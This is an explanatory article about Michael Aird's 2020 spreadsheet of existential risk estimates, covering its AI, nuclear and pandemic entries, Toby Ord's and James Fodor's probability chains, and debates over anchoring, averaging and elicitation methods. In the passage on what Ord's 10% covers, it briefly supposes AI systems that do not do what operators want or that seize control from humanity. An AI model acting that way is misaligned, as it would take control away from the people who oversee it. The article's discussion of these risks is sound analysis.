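# Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates (2020)

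## What the database contains and how it was made

Michael Aird's database of existential risk estimates is a public spreadsheet. Each row gives the probability that a researcher, writer or group of survey respondents assigned to human extinction, or to another outcome about as bad, from causes that include artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Aird, who then worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, announced the spreadsheet on 15 April 2020 under the username MichaelA on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good with their money and careers. He set out to include every such estimate he could find (MichaelA, 2020, *Database of existential risk estimates*).

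The rows in the database describe different kinds of event. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Aird reported in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020) that Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020, recognises three forms of it: extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a dystopia without escape. Extinction, the death of all humans, is therefore narrower than existential catastrophe, and one person can put 5% on the first and 10% on the second without contradiction. Ord dates the catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come before anybody dies. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (2020) that, with an asteroid, this is the last moment when a mission to deflect it could have launched.

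An existential risk estimate is a stated probability that an existential catastrophe, or an outcome about as extreme, will happen. It is unconditional if it takes into account everything the estimator expects people to do about the danger, and conditional if it holds only under a stated condition. Aird (2020) copied an example of both from Ord's interview. Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century at about 5%, and the chance that such a war would end humanity's potential at about 2%. Multiplying the 5% by the 2%, which is conditional on the war, gives 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000, which is Ord's unconditional estimate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

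### Origin

The idea for the database came from a comment thread on Aird's post about *The Precipice*, in which Ord gives his own probability for each of the main risks. A reader with the username MichaelStJules asked whether anyone else had put as much work into any of these estimates, and how close their figures were to Ord's. Aird could name only one comparably broad source, a small survey from 2008. He had not seen the other, scattered estimates collected anywhere, and replied that it would be good if somebody collected them, with prominent warnings against anchoring (the tendency to stay close to a number one has already seen). He soon began doing this himself.

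After starting the database, Aird found that others had already compiled similar estimates. The appendix to *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard, and many of Aird's rows came straight from it. An earlier version of that review appears at the end of a working paper, *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* (Rowe and Beard, 2018). The appendix lacked Ord's estimates, because the 2020 paper was first published in December 2019, a few months before his book. It also lacked estimates from informal sources, such as articles by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Aird thought a list that readers could keep extending was still worth having, mainly to reduce the influence of one or two familiar sources.

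### Layout and upkeep

Aird's announcement first links to a copy of the spreadsheet with the questions but no answers, so that readers can write down their own estimates before they look at other people's.

The database opens with a sheet of instructions and warnings. The main sheet contains what Aird calls "existential-risk-level estimates", most of them unconditional. Conditional estimates are on a separate sheet. Another sheet covers somewhat less extreme outcomes, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic on the scale of the Spanish flu, but Aird deliberately included few of these estimates because they are much easier to find elsewhere. Each sheet of estimates is grouped by cause: total risk, AI, biological risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change, natural risks and miscellaneous risks.

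Each row lists the estimator, the date, the event, the estimate and the source. Other columns show whether Aird had properly read the source himself, whether the estimate appears in the appendix by Beard and colleagues, and his notes. Aird had read Ord's book and the report on the 2008 survey, but he marked "No" in the reading column for most of the other estimates that appear in the appendix. He copied those from the appendix rather than from the original sources.

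Aird converted every estimate into a percentage and kept the original wording in brackets where it differed. He entered Ord's "1 in 6" as about 17%. Some conversions required interpretation. The philosopher John Leslie wrote in 1996 that humanity's chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries was "perhaps as high as 70 percent", and Aird entered this as a risk "at or above 30%". He took a range of 2–20% from an 80,000 Hours article on nuclear security, multiplied it by 30%, entered the result as 0.6–6%, and noted that he might have misread the writer.

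A final sheet lists sources he had left out or not yet worked through, with his reasons. He left out a survey of online crowd-workers because the general public's guesses interested him less. He also left out a remark by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who had said he would bet at 99.99% that no asteroid would drive humanity extinct this century. Aird suspected that Critch had given the number to make a point.

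Aird meant the spreadsheet as a "living document". Readers could suggest additions or corrections in comments, which he promised to check regularly. In July 2020, Pablo Stafforini, another Forum user, replied to Aird's announcement with a quotation from Frank Tipler, who thinks that humans "will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the number blank, explaining that people who say something will happen do not always mean that its probability is above 50%. When Stafforini posted forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive, Aird left them out because they did not estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

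By December 2021, Aird had a list of improvements in mind, which he was building into a separate database of nuclear risk estimates. He offered to hand over the original to anyone who would make a better version. The offer is still on the front sheet, which he last marked as updated on 1 May 2023.

### The AI entries

By 20 May 2020, five weeks after the launch, the database held estimates of AI risk from the 2008 survey, a 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, and a 2016 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom of people in the AI field. It also held a figure from a 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, and the personal estimates of Ord, Armstrong, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Buck Shlegeris and James Fodor. Christiano, Shah and Shlegeris work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Fodor had written a long criticism of Ord's book.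 The table follows Aird's descriptions closely. It records what these people said at the time, and some have surely changed their minds.

| Estimator | Year | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from "unaligned AI" | ~10% |
| Conference survey | 2008 | Human extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% (median) |
| Machine-learning researchers | 2017 | "Extremely bad (e.g. extinction)" long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence | 5% |
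| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2016 | "Extremely bad" long-run impact, given that human-level machine intelligence exists | 18% (mean) |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Collapse without recovery, or the end of all human life, from AI within 100 years | 0–10% |
| Christiano | 2019 | Share of the future's expected value lost to the risk of failing to align AI | ~10% |
| Shah | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI that works against humans | ~5% |
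| Armstrong | 2014 | Humanity not surviving AI | 33, 40 or 50% |
| Shlegeris | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | 50% |
| Fodor | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years | 0.05% |

People in the field had quoted the 2008 survey for years. It was an informal questionnaire given to participants at a conference that July, to which Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had invited experts on different dangers. The Oxford Martin School's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes the conference, and *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the survey results in five pages. For each of eight dangers, respondents gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median answers were 10%, 5% and 5% for superintelligent AI, and 60%, 5% and 0.05% for the worst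 natural pandemic. The AI figures suggest that the typical respondent thought an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone, though equal medians need not come from the same people. The median for extinction from all causes together was 19%.

Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take the results with a grain of salt. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians if some of the blanks meant zero. Aird learned from the appendix by Beard and colleagues that only 13 people had taken part. The appendix lists the predictions for single causes as having no time frame, but Aird read them as running to 2100. His reading is supported by the report's opening, which describes the questions as being about disasters "before 2100".

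The estimates from the two surveys of AI specialists have no end date. Müller and Bostrom asked their respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, so Aird put the resulting 18% on the conditional sheet. Anyone who doubts that such machines will ever exist would have to lower that figure to get an unconditional one. The 18% is also a mean, which a few very high answers can raise well above the median.

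Shah's estimates depend heavily on the conditions attached to them. His 5% allows for people's efforts to prevent the catastrophe. He put the chance at about 10% without further work by longtermists (people who give priority to the far future). He put it at about 70%, with "way more uncertainty", if AI capabilities were to jump suddenly instead of growing step by step. Aird marked the 5% and the 10% as his own reading of remarks that Shah may not have meant very literally, and noted that Shah seemed to have since raised them to about 9% and 15%.

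Christiano's 10% is a loss of expected value, which is a different quantity from Ord's 10%. Expected value is the average value of possible futures, each weighted by its probability, so a 10% loss could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Christiano said of his estimate, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

Shlegeris's estimate of 50% is a thousand times Fodor's 0.05%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. Shlegeris gave no time limit when he spoke of "the probability of AI-induced existential risk", and Aird inferred from the context that he meant a catastrophe. Fodor's figure covers 100 years and a single pathway, excluding the misuse of AI and competition between powerful AI systems. But these differences probably account for only a small part of the gap, with the rest reflecting disagreement between the two about the risk.

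The oldest estimate of total existential risk that readers are likely to recognise is Bostrom's. In 2002 he put the chance that "existential disaster will do us in" at 25% or more, again without giving a time frame. The same group of rows includes the philosopher Will MacAskill's estimate of 1% for existential risk in the twenty-first century.

### Taking Ord's figure apart

Ord's 10% for AI is an entry that a reader can work through. He explained it to Wiblin and colleagues as a product. There is about a 50% chance that humanity creates something more intelligent than itself this century. If it does, there is an 80% chance that humans come through the transition still in charge of their future, which leaves a 20% chance that they do not:

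0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

The database splits this reasoning across three sheets. The 50% is on the sheet for less extreme outcomes, the 20% on the sheet for conditional estimates, and the 10% on the main sheet. Aird's notes also record Ord's reasons. Ord based the 50% partly on surveys in which both AI experts and the public gave about that figure, and he thought the onus was on anyone with a very different number to justify it. For the 20%, he pointed to the researchers trying to align AI with human values, who were finding the work extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful about it".

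Aird was less sure what the 10% covers. In his earlier post he listed five ways in which AI might bring about a catastrophe. A system might not try to do what its operators want, or it might try and make a disastrous mistake. It might do what a malicious operator wants. It might pursue values that people mistakenly believe they hold, or it might destabilise something else, such as nuclear deterrence, as a side effect. Ord writes mostly about a system that seizes control, but he also mentions misuse and a gradual shift to an AI-run world. Aird could not tell whether these further threats were included in the 10%, negligible, or missing from the estimates.

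Ord says that his figures show the right order of magnitude and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird also thought this sounded remarkably certain for such a subject. MichaelStJules suggested that the factor of 3 might just restate the claim about order of magnitude, because a number rounded to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale can be off by at most the square root of ten, or about 3.16.

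Fodor replied to Ord in the same form, with a chain of probabilities. He agreed that AI able to outperform people at essentially everything was about as likely as not to be created this century. He then gave a 10% chance to each of three further conditions: that the AI gains the power to usurp humanity, that it has a reason to, and that it either kills everyone or stays dominant permanently.

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005

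Fodor's estimate is 0.05%, two hundred times lower than Ord's. Both men put the chance of the invention at 50%, so they disagree only about what follows. Ord gives the loss of humanity's future a 1 in 5 chance, and Fodor gives it 1 in 1,000. Fodor warned against taking his numbers very seriously and offered them mainly to show how much he disagreed with Ord. In the comments, Shah criticised some of the inputs and proposed substantially higher ones.

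Ord puts the total existential risk over the century at 1 in 6, with AI making up well over half of it. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers come next, at 1 in 30 each, while nuclear war and climate change each get 1 in 1,000. The 1 in 6 is an unconditional estimate, for which Ord assumes that humanity will recognize these dangers and act. If people carry on mostly ignoring them, Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, his best guess is about 1 in 3. He compared the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which humanity will probably remove before pulling the trigger. He preferred the lower number as his headline because it is what a probability ordinarily means, and because "business as usual" is hard to define.

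Beard and colleagues generally treat the claims in their review as assuming business as usual, and suspect that this assumption overstates the danger. Rows from their appendix may therefore describe a world that does less to reduce the risks than the one behind Ord's 1 in 6. Aird first left out Ord's doubled figure because he thought the relevant passage in the book might be a "somewhat poetic" illustration rather than an estimate. But Ord had stated the figure plainly enough in the interview, and Aird later entered about 33% on the conditional sheet.

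## The case for collecting estimates in one place

People who want to reduce existential risk must choose whether to work on AI, pandemics, nuclear war or other dangers, and the choice depends partly on how likely each one is to end in catastrophe. Aird thought they had very little information about this. He bet that most readers of his announcement had seen the extinction estimates from the 2008 conference survey. Three 80,000 Hours articles referred to the survey, and he believed it had influenced his own change of career. Yet Millett and Snyder-Beattie, whose work on biological risks is also in the database, had called its estimates "highly subjective and unreliable". The survey didn't adjust for response bias (people who answer may differ from people who don't), and nobody had checked beforehand how good the respondents were at giving probabilities. Aird expected Ord's estimates to take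 over the survey's role, perhaps for another dozen years.

Aird saw two problems with relying on so few sources. People choose careers and causes with less information than they could have. They may also anchor on the few numbers they know and get caught in an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it, so their agreement adds little evidence. A cascade is hard to detect. In a comment on *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird asked what to conclude if somebody else worked as hard as Ord and came up with similar numbers. The agreement might mean that Ord was about right, or that the second person had started from Ord's figures.

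Aird had little confidence in the individual estimates. There is no record of past human extinctions to learn from. Many estimates are quick guesses, and the people who make them tend to be unusually worried about the subject. Research by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, suggests that experts are often unreliable even about events a few years away. Aird saw these problems as a reason to look at more estimates rather than ignore them, because the less trustworthy each estimate is, the riskier it is to depend on one or two.

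Aird thought it might be ideal for readers to work out their own estimates instead, but most had already seen somebody else's. He also suspected that experts would do better than people who had spent little time on the question, though he knew of no direct evidence of this.

Aird accepted that the database might be worse than having no public estimates at all. But a handful of estimates were already public in scattered places, and people often quoted one set at a time, sometimes as if it were definitive. This is the most persuasive part of his case because it holds even if the estimates are poor, since readers of the database would still see each one alongside others.

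### Anchors in many directions

Aird hoped that a variety of estimates would "throw anchors in many directions", so that their pulls on the reader would partly cancel out. This works only if the estimators' errors are not all in the same direction. On a logarithmic scale, where errors by a factor of ten up or down count equally, each estimate has three parts:

log(estimate) = log(true risk) + shared error + individual error

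As the collection grows, individual errors tend to offset one another, but any error the estimators share stays the same size. If everybody has overestimated a risk by a factor of three, a reader who takes the middle of thirty estimates will still overestimate it by a factor of three, and will probably be more confident than before. Aird's remark about unusually worried estimators is a reason to expect a shared error, and the front sheet warns that many of them had probably seen each other's figures.

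Collecting estimates also shows how much they differ, a benefit that does not depend on errors cancelling. Someone who has read only Ord may take his 10% as the expert view of AI risk, but after seeing Fodor's 0.05% and Shlegeris's 50%, they can't treat any of the three as settled. In *The importance and challenges of estimating existential risk*, a proposal for a discussion session, Aird said that readers could otherwise overlook both the "vast disagreements" and whatever consensus did exist. The database held about 70 estimates by then.

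Aird also thought rough numbers were probably much more useful for decisions than words such as "plausible". A "remote possibility" of extinction from nuclear war could mean one in a billion, which most people would ignore, or one in a hundred, which would justify a great deal of work. Two people can agree on the phrase while their beliefs differ by a factor of ten million. Comparisons in words are vague in the same way, since if AI is "more dangerous" than gamma-ray bursts, it could be twice as dangerous or a million times as dangerous.

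### Aird's earlier doubts about explicit numbers

In *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (2020), three months before he launched the database, Aird worked through the objections to stating beliefs as numbers. For each objection, he asked whether the problem is worse with numbers than with the alternatives, which range from trusting one's gut to deliberating at length in words.

Some of the objections are weak when applied to existential risk. Building a model takes time, and Aird would not build one to choose headphones, but here the stakes are much higher. A model can also leave out things an expert knows but cannot state. Aird retells a story from the psychologist Gary Klein about a fire lieutenant who ordered his crew out of a house just before the floor collapsed. The lieutenant worked out what had made him uneasy only when Klein questioned him: the room was too hot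 and the fire too quiet. People develop this kind of intuition where the same cues recur and feedback is quick and clear. Nobody gets such feedback about human extinction, so there is little reason to expect an expert's gut feeling to be more accurate than an explicit estimate.

Overconfidence is a more serious worry. Chris Smith, a critic whom Aird quotes, warned that people who treat hunches as well-grounded probabilities may wrongly come to believe they have a reliable method, and may then see less need for further research. Aird thought numbers could make both problems better or worse. An estimator can give a wide range instead of a single figure and show how much the result changes when the inputs do. Calculating the value of further research also requires probabilities. Ozzie Gooen added in the comments that people can check stated probabilities against what happens, although that advantage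 mostly disappears for a catastrophe that can happen only once.

Aird also considered the optimizer's curse, in which anyone who ranks options by uncertain estimates and picks the top one tends to pick an option they have overestimated. The same applies to ranking dangers. *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) gives an example with two threats. Threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. A researcher estimates B almost correctly at 1.1% but puts A at 2%, so A ranks first with an estimate eight times too high.

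titotal then simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. Most of the true risks are tiny, and about two thirds of the estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate of the top-ranked threat was about 60,000-fold. titotal says this could be wrong by orders of magnitude, since there is no data on the true distribution of such risks. The simulated researcher also takes every estimate at face value. Somebody who knew that most threats were tiny and that errors were this large would mark down a surprisingly high result before acting on it. Gooen thought statistical methods could make that correction, while Smith doubted it because the necessary data mostly doesn't exist.

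Aird took the optimizer's curse seriously but was not sure that using numbers makes it worse, since people who compare options informally also favour the ones they have overrated. He suggested that asking several people for the inputs would partly protect against it. A collection of estimates could help in the same way, but only to the extent that the estimators make different mistakes.

Aird conceded more on anchoring. Jason Schukraft of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had declined to publish numerical scores for how likely various invertebrates are to be sentient, because he expected the numbers to "steal the show" whatever caveats came with them. Aird agreed that this was a real drawback of publishing estimates, that caveats would not remove it, and that numbers probably made it worse. Schukraft also feared for his organisation's reputation among scientists, who might see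 such figures as a sign of poor rigour. Aird accepted this too, but noted that people from the hard sciences may find purely verbal judgments "hand-wavey".

Aird concluded that some of the downsides of giving numbers, particularly overconfidence and neglect of further research, might be worse without them. But the optimizer's curse, anchoring and damage to reputation may grow as the probabilities become less trustworthy. That counts against publishing existential risk estimates, which are among the least trustworthy probabilities people give. Aird's answer was that such estimates were already in circulation, and people were anchoring on very few of them.

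### Good practice for estimators

Aird provided the blank spreadsheet for first guesses, and also invited people to post links to their own estimates in the database. He suggested they note how they had reached their estimates, which earlier ones they had seen, and whether they had been thinking of those at the time. He thought it might be worth pooling the results and tracking how independent each one was. David Manheim, another commenter, replied that the forecasting site Metaculus basically did this already. Aird encouraged people to answer the questions there as well, but pointed out that they left gaps. For example, Metaculus had a question about the deaths of more than 95% of people, but he also wanted estimates for 100%, and for a lasting dystopia.

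Estimates are more useful when readers know what the estimator had already taken into account. For example, Aird (2020) noted in the database that Shah had described his 5% as his opinion before updating on other people's views. Aird calls this an "independent impression". Readers learn more from it than from a figure Shah had already adjusted towards his colleagues' estimates, because it adds a judgment that theirs do not contain.

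Estimators also need to say exactly what they are estimating. A reader with the username amandango asked for more consistent questions so that people's forecasts would be comparable. Aird agreed but said he would start with clarity, because it was often hard to tell what a prediction was about. A clear entry includes the event, the period and any conditions. For example, someone might put the chance of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, taking into account the safety work they expect, and add that they had already seen Ord's 10% estimate.

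The last argument concerns the reasoning behind the estimates. David Kristoffersson, Aird's colleague at Convergence Analysis, said in the comments that breaking an estimate down into its causes lets people improve it and discuss it in detail. Aird replied with a passage from Beard and colleagues about a method that Tonn and Stiefel call evidential reasoning. The estimator states how far each piece of evidence supports survival and how far it supports extinction, leaving out any prior belief. For example, evidence that humans adapt well to environmental change might count 30% towards surviving the next thousand years and 10% against. The two numbers need not add up to 100%, because one piece of evidence leaves much undecided. A formula then combines all the pieces. Others can see which piece of evidence they dispute. Kristoffersson also worried that if more estimates were collected, poor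 ones might swamp the better ones.

### Do unconditional estimates help anyone decide?

A commenter, ofer, liked the separate sheet for conditional estimates and said one could argue that the unconditional ones are not directly relevant to decisions. Aird answered that he would act differently if he learned that AI was 100 times riskier than engineered pandemics, or the reverse. ofer agreed, but said this was because learning this would also change his view of what happens if people make no further effort.

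ofer illustrated the point with two people, Alice and Bob. Alice tells Bob that there is a 5% chance everyone will die because of some danger X. The 5% already includes whatever Bob and the rest of humanity will do about X, so if he believes it, there seems to be nothing left for him to change. More likely, ofer thought, he will decide that Alice is a crackpot. Suppose she says instead that there is a 10% chance everyone will die if humanity does not take X seriously. ofer suspected that Bob would then be more likely to think about the problem.

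Aird replied that Alice could explain the 5% as a forecast made without knowing how much effort people will make. She might put the risk at 1% if humanity takes X somewhat more seriously than she expects, and below 0.1% if it takes X as seriously as it should. The 10% needs explaining too, because that estimate is compatible with a 10% risk even if humanity tries very hard. ofer suggested that their real disagreement might be about how many people in Bob's position would talk themselves out of believing the unconditional number.

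ofer is right that a decision depends on the difference an action would make, and Aird himself said that pairs of conditional estimates would be the most useful, such as the risk if nobody in the effective altruism community works on it and the risk if many of them do. But an unconditional estimate puts a ceiling on that difference. If the risk is 5% with all expected efforts counted in, additional work can lower it by at most five percentage points. If it is one in a million, no amount of additional work can lower it by more than that.

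### Use of the database

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, supplied one of the later entries. While he was answering questions on the Forum in July 2020, a reader asked how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe in the next century. He gave 0.1–1%, which he considered more than enough to justify a lot of work and concern. Aird added the estimate to the database and told him it was the second-lowest he had come across, after Fodor's. Garfinkel thought it was low for people working on AI safety from a long-term perspective, but not uniquely so. Aird guessed that this was true, since few of them had published a number. Others with low estimates may never have had an occasion to share them, as Garfinkel did when the reader asked.

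In February 2021 Risto Uuk told Aird that he had found a couple of sources in the database that he hadn't known about. He was writing about existential risks and the European Union's role in reducing them for the Foresight Centre, a think-tank at the Estonian parliament, and was covering the probabilities of catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and climate change. Metaforecast, a search tool for forecasts, also imported rows from the spreadsheet. They appear under the label "X-risk estimates" in *Daily commit*, a log of changes to the tool's data.

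More than fifty other posts and comments link to Aird's announcement, several of them his own. They include a fund's grant recommendations from 2021 and a donor's account of where to give in 2024. One of the latest, NunoSempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (2026), reviews ways to decide how cost-effective a project must be to deserve funding. SoGive, a charity-research organisation, had commissioned the review some years earlier. A link shows that a writer knew of the database, but a grant or career that changed because of it would be much stronger evidence of its influence.

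In his December 2021 self-review, Aird still counted the announcement among his most useful posts and said he often saw people cite or recommend it, though he found the text "a bit too meandering and self-doubting". He thought it "kind of crazy" that nothing very similar had existed before. The work was simple and didn't take him very long, and he did it within four months of his first Forum post.

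## The case against comparing and averaging the estimates

Readers who see estimates side by side will compare them, and some will average them. Aird warns on the front sheet that most estimates within a category are not of exactly the same thing. Other critics object that the estimators influence one another and that many of the numbers had little work put into them. Vaden Masrani thinks nobody can justify such numbers.

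### Different events and periods

The conditional sheet has two estimates of how badly a nuclear war might end. Ord gave a 2% chance that a full-scale war would destroy humanity's potential. Luke Oman, an atmospheric scientist, gave a 0.001–0.01% chance that nobody would survive if the war put 150 million tonnes of soot in the air. Ord's number is at least 200 times higher, but the two may not disagree, because Ord also counts a collapse without recovery and Oman counts only extinction.

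Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, put this distinction into a formula in his reply to the review of methods by Beard and colleagues, *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe* (Baum, 2020):

P(existential catastrophe) = P₁ × P₂, where P₂ = P(S ≥ S_T)

P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war. S is the event's severity, and S_T is the lowest severity that counts as an existential catastrophe. Baum set S_T at the collapse of civilisation, a lower threshold than Ord's. In a comment on the paper, Aird added that people are unsure where the threshold lies. Nobody knows whether the collapse of every state and the death of 99% of the population would rule out a recovery. Two people who expect the same war can therefore report different risks.

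*Existential Risk Assessment* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020), a reply to Baum, notes that "existential catastrophe" can be a normative term as well as a descriptive one. For example, whether a stable but unpleasant world has lost its potential depends partly on what one values.

Some comparisons are still useful despite these mismatches, because the direction of the mismatch is often known. Extinction can't be more likely than existential catastrophe over the same period, and a longer period can't contain less risk than a shorter one inside it. The 2008 survey's median for extinction by 2100 was 19%, while Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe by 2120 is about 17%. The survey's figure is higher even though it covers a narrower event and fewer years. These differences can't explain the gap and, if anything, make the disagreement look smaller than it is.

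### Estimators who influence one another

Averaging cancels out errors only to the extent that they are independent. Beard and colleagues warn that a larger group can even do worse than a smaller one if the members share a bias or defer to one another.

A standard formula shows how much dependence matters. If every pair of estimators has errors with correlation ρ, then n estimates are worth only as much as this number of independent ones:

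n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With eight estimators and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8. Adding more estimators with the same correlation could not raise it above 2. Nobody has measured the correlation for the people in the database, so 0.5 is only an illustration.

Some of the borrowing is easy to see. Ord took his 50% chance of superhuman AI partly from surveys, and Fodor accepted Ord's figure. The nuclear section has a row from David Denkenberger, who works on feeding people after disasters, and another from Anders Sandberg, who adapted Denkenberger's model. Denkenberger's estimate of the damage came from a survey he sent to 31 researchers, and he was one of the seven who replied.

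But people using the same model can still give very different estimates. Denkenberger put the yearly loss of humanity's future potential from nuclear war at about 0.29%, and Sandberg put it at 0.051%. For a 10% shortfall in world agriculture, Denkenberger gave 0.15% and Sandberg gave 0.00023%, a difference of about 650 times.

Some of the estimators may have become unusually worried because of what they found, so their worry isn't necessarily a bias. Readers can't tell from a list of estimates whether the findings caused the worry. Beard and colleagues suggest anonymous remote surveys to reduce the estimators' influence on one another, but doubt that this is enough in such close-knit fields.

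Dependence is a good reason to distrust a narrow range around an average, but not to go back to a single estimate.

### Guesses, and better ways of asking

Christiano said he would give different numbers if asked again. He was unusually frank, but estimates based on opinion are common. Beard and colleagues found that 45% of the 66 sources in their review relied at least partly on opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. These included every source on AI.

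A calculated estimate is not necessarily better. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated the risk of a pandemic from research that modifies influenza viruses, as did Ron Fouchier. Both estimates used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails, but the results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Beard and colleagues compared ten methods on four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to small research groups, and usefulness for policy and communication. They call their ratings informal.

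| Method | What it involves | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Reasoning from general premises | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Projecting from past events or multiplying a few simple steps | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Mapping the combinations of failures that lead to disaster | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
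| Bayesian networks | Linking causes by conditional probabilities and updating them | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapted large models | Reworking, for example, a climate model | High | High | Very low | High |
| Individual opinion | Stating one's own judgment | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Averaging many judgments | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted surveys | Giving some people's judgments more weight | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
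| Structured elicitation | Training experts, questioning them closely or having them exchange reasons | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Trading on the outcome | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

They found no method that was clearly best, but thought researchers should use structured elicitation much more, particularly for AI, where ordinary surveys were the norm. The best-known version is the Delphi technique. A panel of experts answers questions, and a facilitator sends round an anonymous summary with everyone's reasons. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them. The panel then answers again, sometimes over several rounds. A newer method, the IDEA protocol, lets experts argue directly and, unlike Delphi, doesn't aim for consensus. The experts give their final estimates anonymously, and the organisers combine them.

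David Manheim's unpublished work with infectious-disease experts shows what careful questioning can add. When Manheim asked about a natural disease that kills a billion people, the experts disputed that this could ever happen. He pointed to other natural events that could be catastrophic, challenged the experts to name a fundamental reason why a disease could not be, and asked what properties such a disease would need. Only one still called it impossible, now on the grounds that public health authorities would always respond well enough. An ordinary survey would have recorded the experts' initial answers as zeros. The experts still refused to let Manheim quote them because they feared for their reputations.

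Structured elicitation has its own problems. The organisers choose the experts, panel members may go along with the group to avoid conflict, and discussion can make their views more extreme.

When a survey asks about each step separately, the product of the median answers can also differ from the median of people's overall estimates. Suppose three people put the probability that superintelligent AI arrives at 10%, 50% and 90%, and the probability of extinction if it arrives at 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively. Their overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median is 9%. Multiplying the median answers for the two steps gives 25%, which matches only one person's estimate.

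Baum found that the easier of the ten methods generally give worse results, so better estimates will take more work. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need the probability of an existential catastrophe, and that analysts should start from a real decision. For instance, if a safety measure is cheap and clearly helps, its supporters may not need to know whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

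Beard and colleagues accepted the trade-off between ease and quality but said the field could easily improve on both. For example, they said a few hours of training can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, and estimators can write down their reasoning with little extra effort. Few estimators had done either. This seems right for the database, where many entries fall so far short of good practice that estimators could improve them without building an elaborate model.

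### Whether such events have probabilities

Masrani thinks better questioning would not help. In *Probabilities Without Measurements*, part of a written debate with Mauricio, who defends such estimates, he borrows an argument from Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*. Popper argues that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow.

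Masrani extends this to probabilities. To say that something has a 10% chance, a forecaster must divide 100% among the possible futures without knowing what they are. One of his examples is a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI, which is also Ord's estimate. He exempts conditional predictions.

Masrani asks how anyone should choose the experts if the 10% is defended as only an expert's degree of belief. Some theologians also study the end of the world, and without measurements he sees nothing to rule out their numbers or anyone else's.

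Mauricio replied that people cannot avoid acting on degrees of belief. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has to judge how likely rain is, and can only try to judge well, using any available data. He also thought it reckless to act only on the best available explanation if the second-best one implies serious danger. Masrani answered that explanations cannot be averaged. He saw no way for beliefs about humanity's future to be accurate, because there are no measured probabilities for them to match.

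Popper's premise supports a weaker conclusion than Masrani draws from it. People can put limits on a risk without foreseeing future discoveries. In one estimate in the database, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall reasoned from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Future discoveries, such as better ways to deflect asteroids, would mostly lower that chance.

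There is no such record for AI, so Masrani's complaint about unconstrained numbers is much stronger there. Many of the conditional estimates don't qualify for his exemption either. For example, Ord's 20% chance that humans lose control if they create something more intelligent than themselves also depends on what researchers discover. But a funder who divides money between AI and asteroids has to judge which is more dangerous, with or without a number. Masrani gives that funder good reason to distrust the 10% estimate, but not to treat 10% and one in a billion as equally reasonable.

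### An average worked through

Michael Dickens averaged estimates from the database in June 2020 for *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, which is about how quickly philanthropists should spend their money. The chance that humanity will die out before they spend it is a reason to spend sooner, so he needed a yearly risk of extinction. He got a median of 0.13% and a mean of 0.20%.

The estimates cover different numbers of years, so they first need converting. If P is the probability over n years, the constant yearly probability p that would produce it is:

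p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

Ord's estimate converts to an annual risk of 1 − 0.83^(1/100), or about 0.19%. A copy of Aird's spreadsheet with added calculation columns makes the same conversion for eight estimates of total risk. The copy is unsigned but may well be the one Dickens used.

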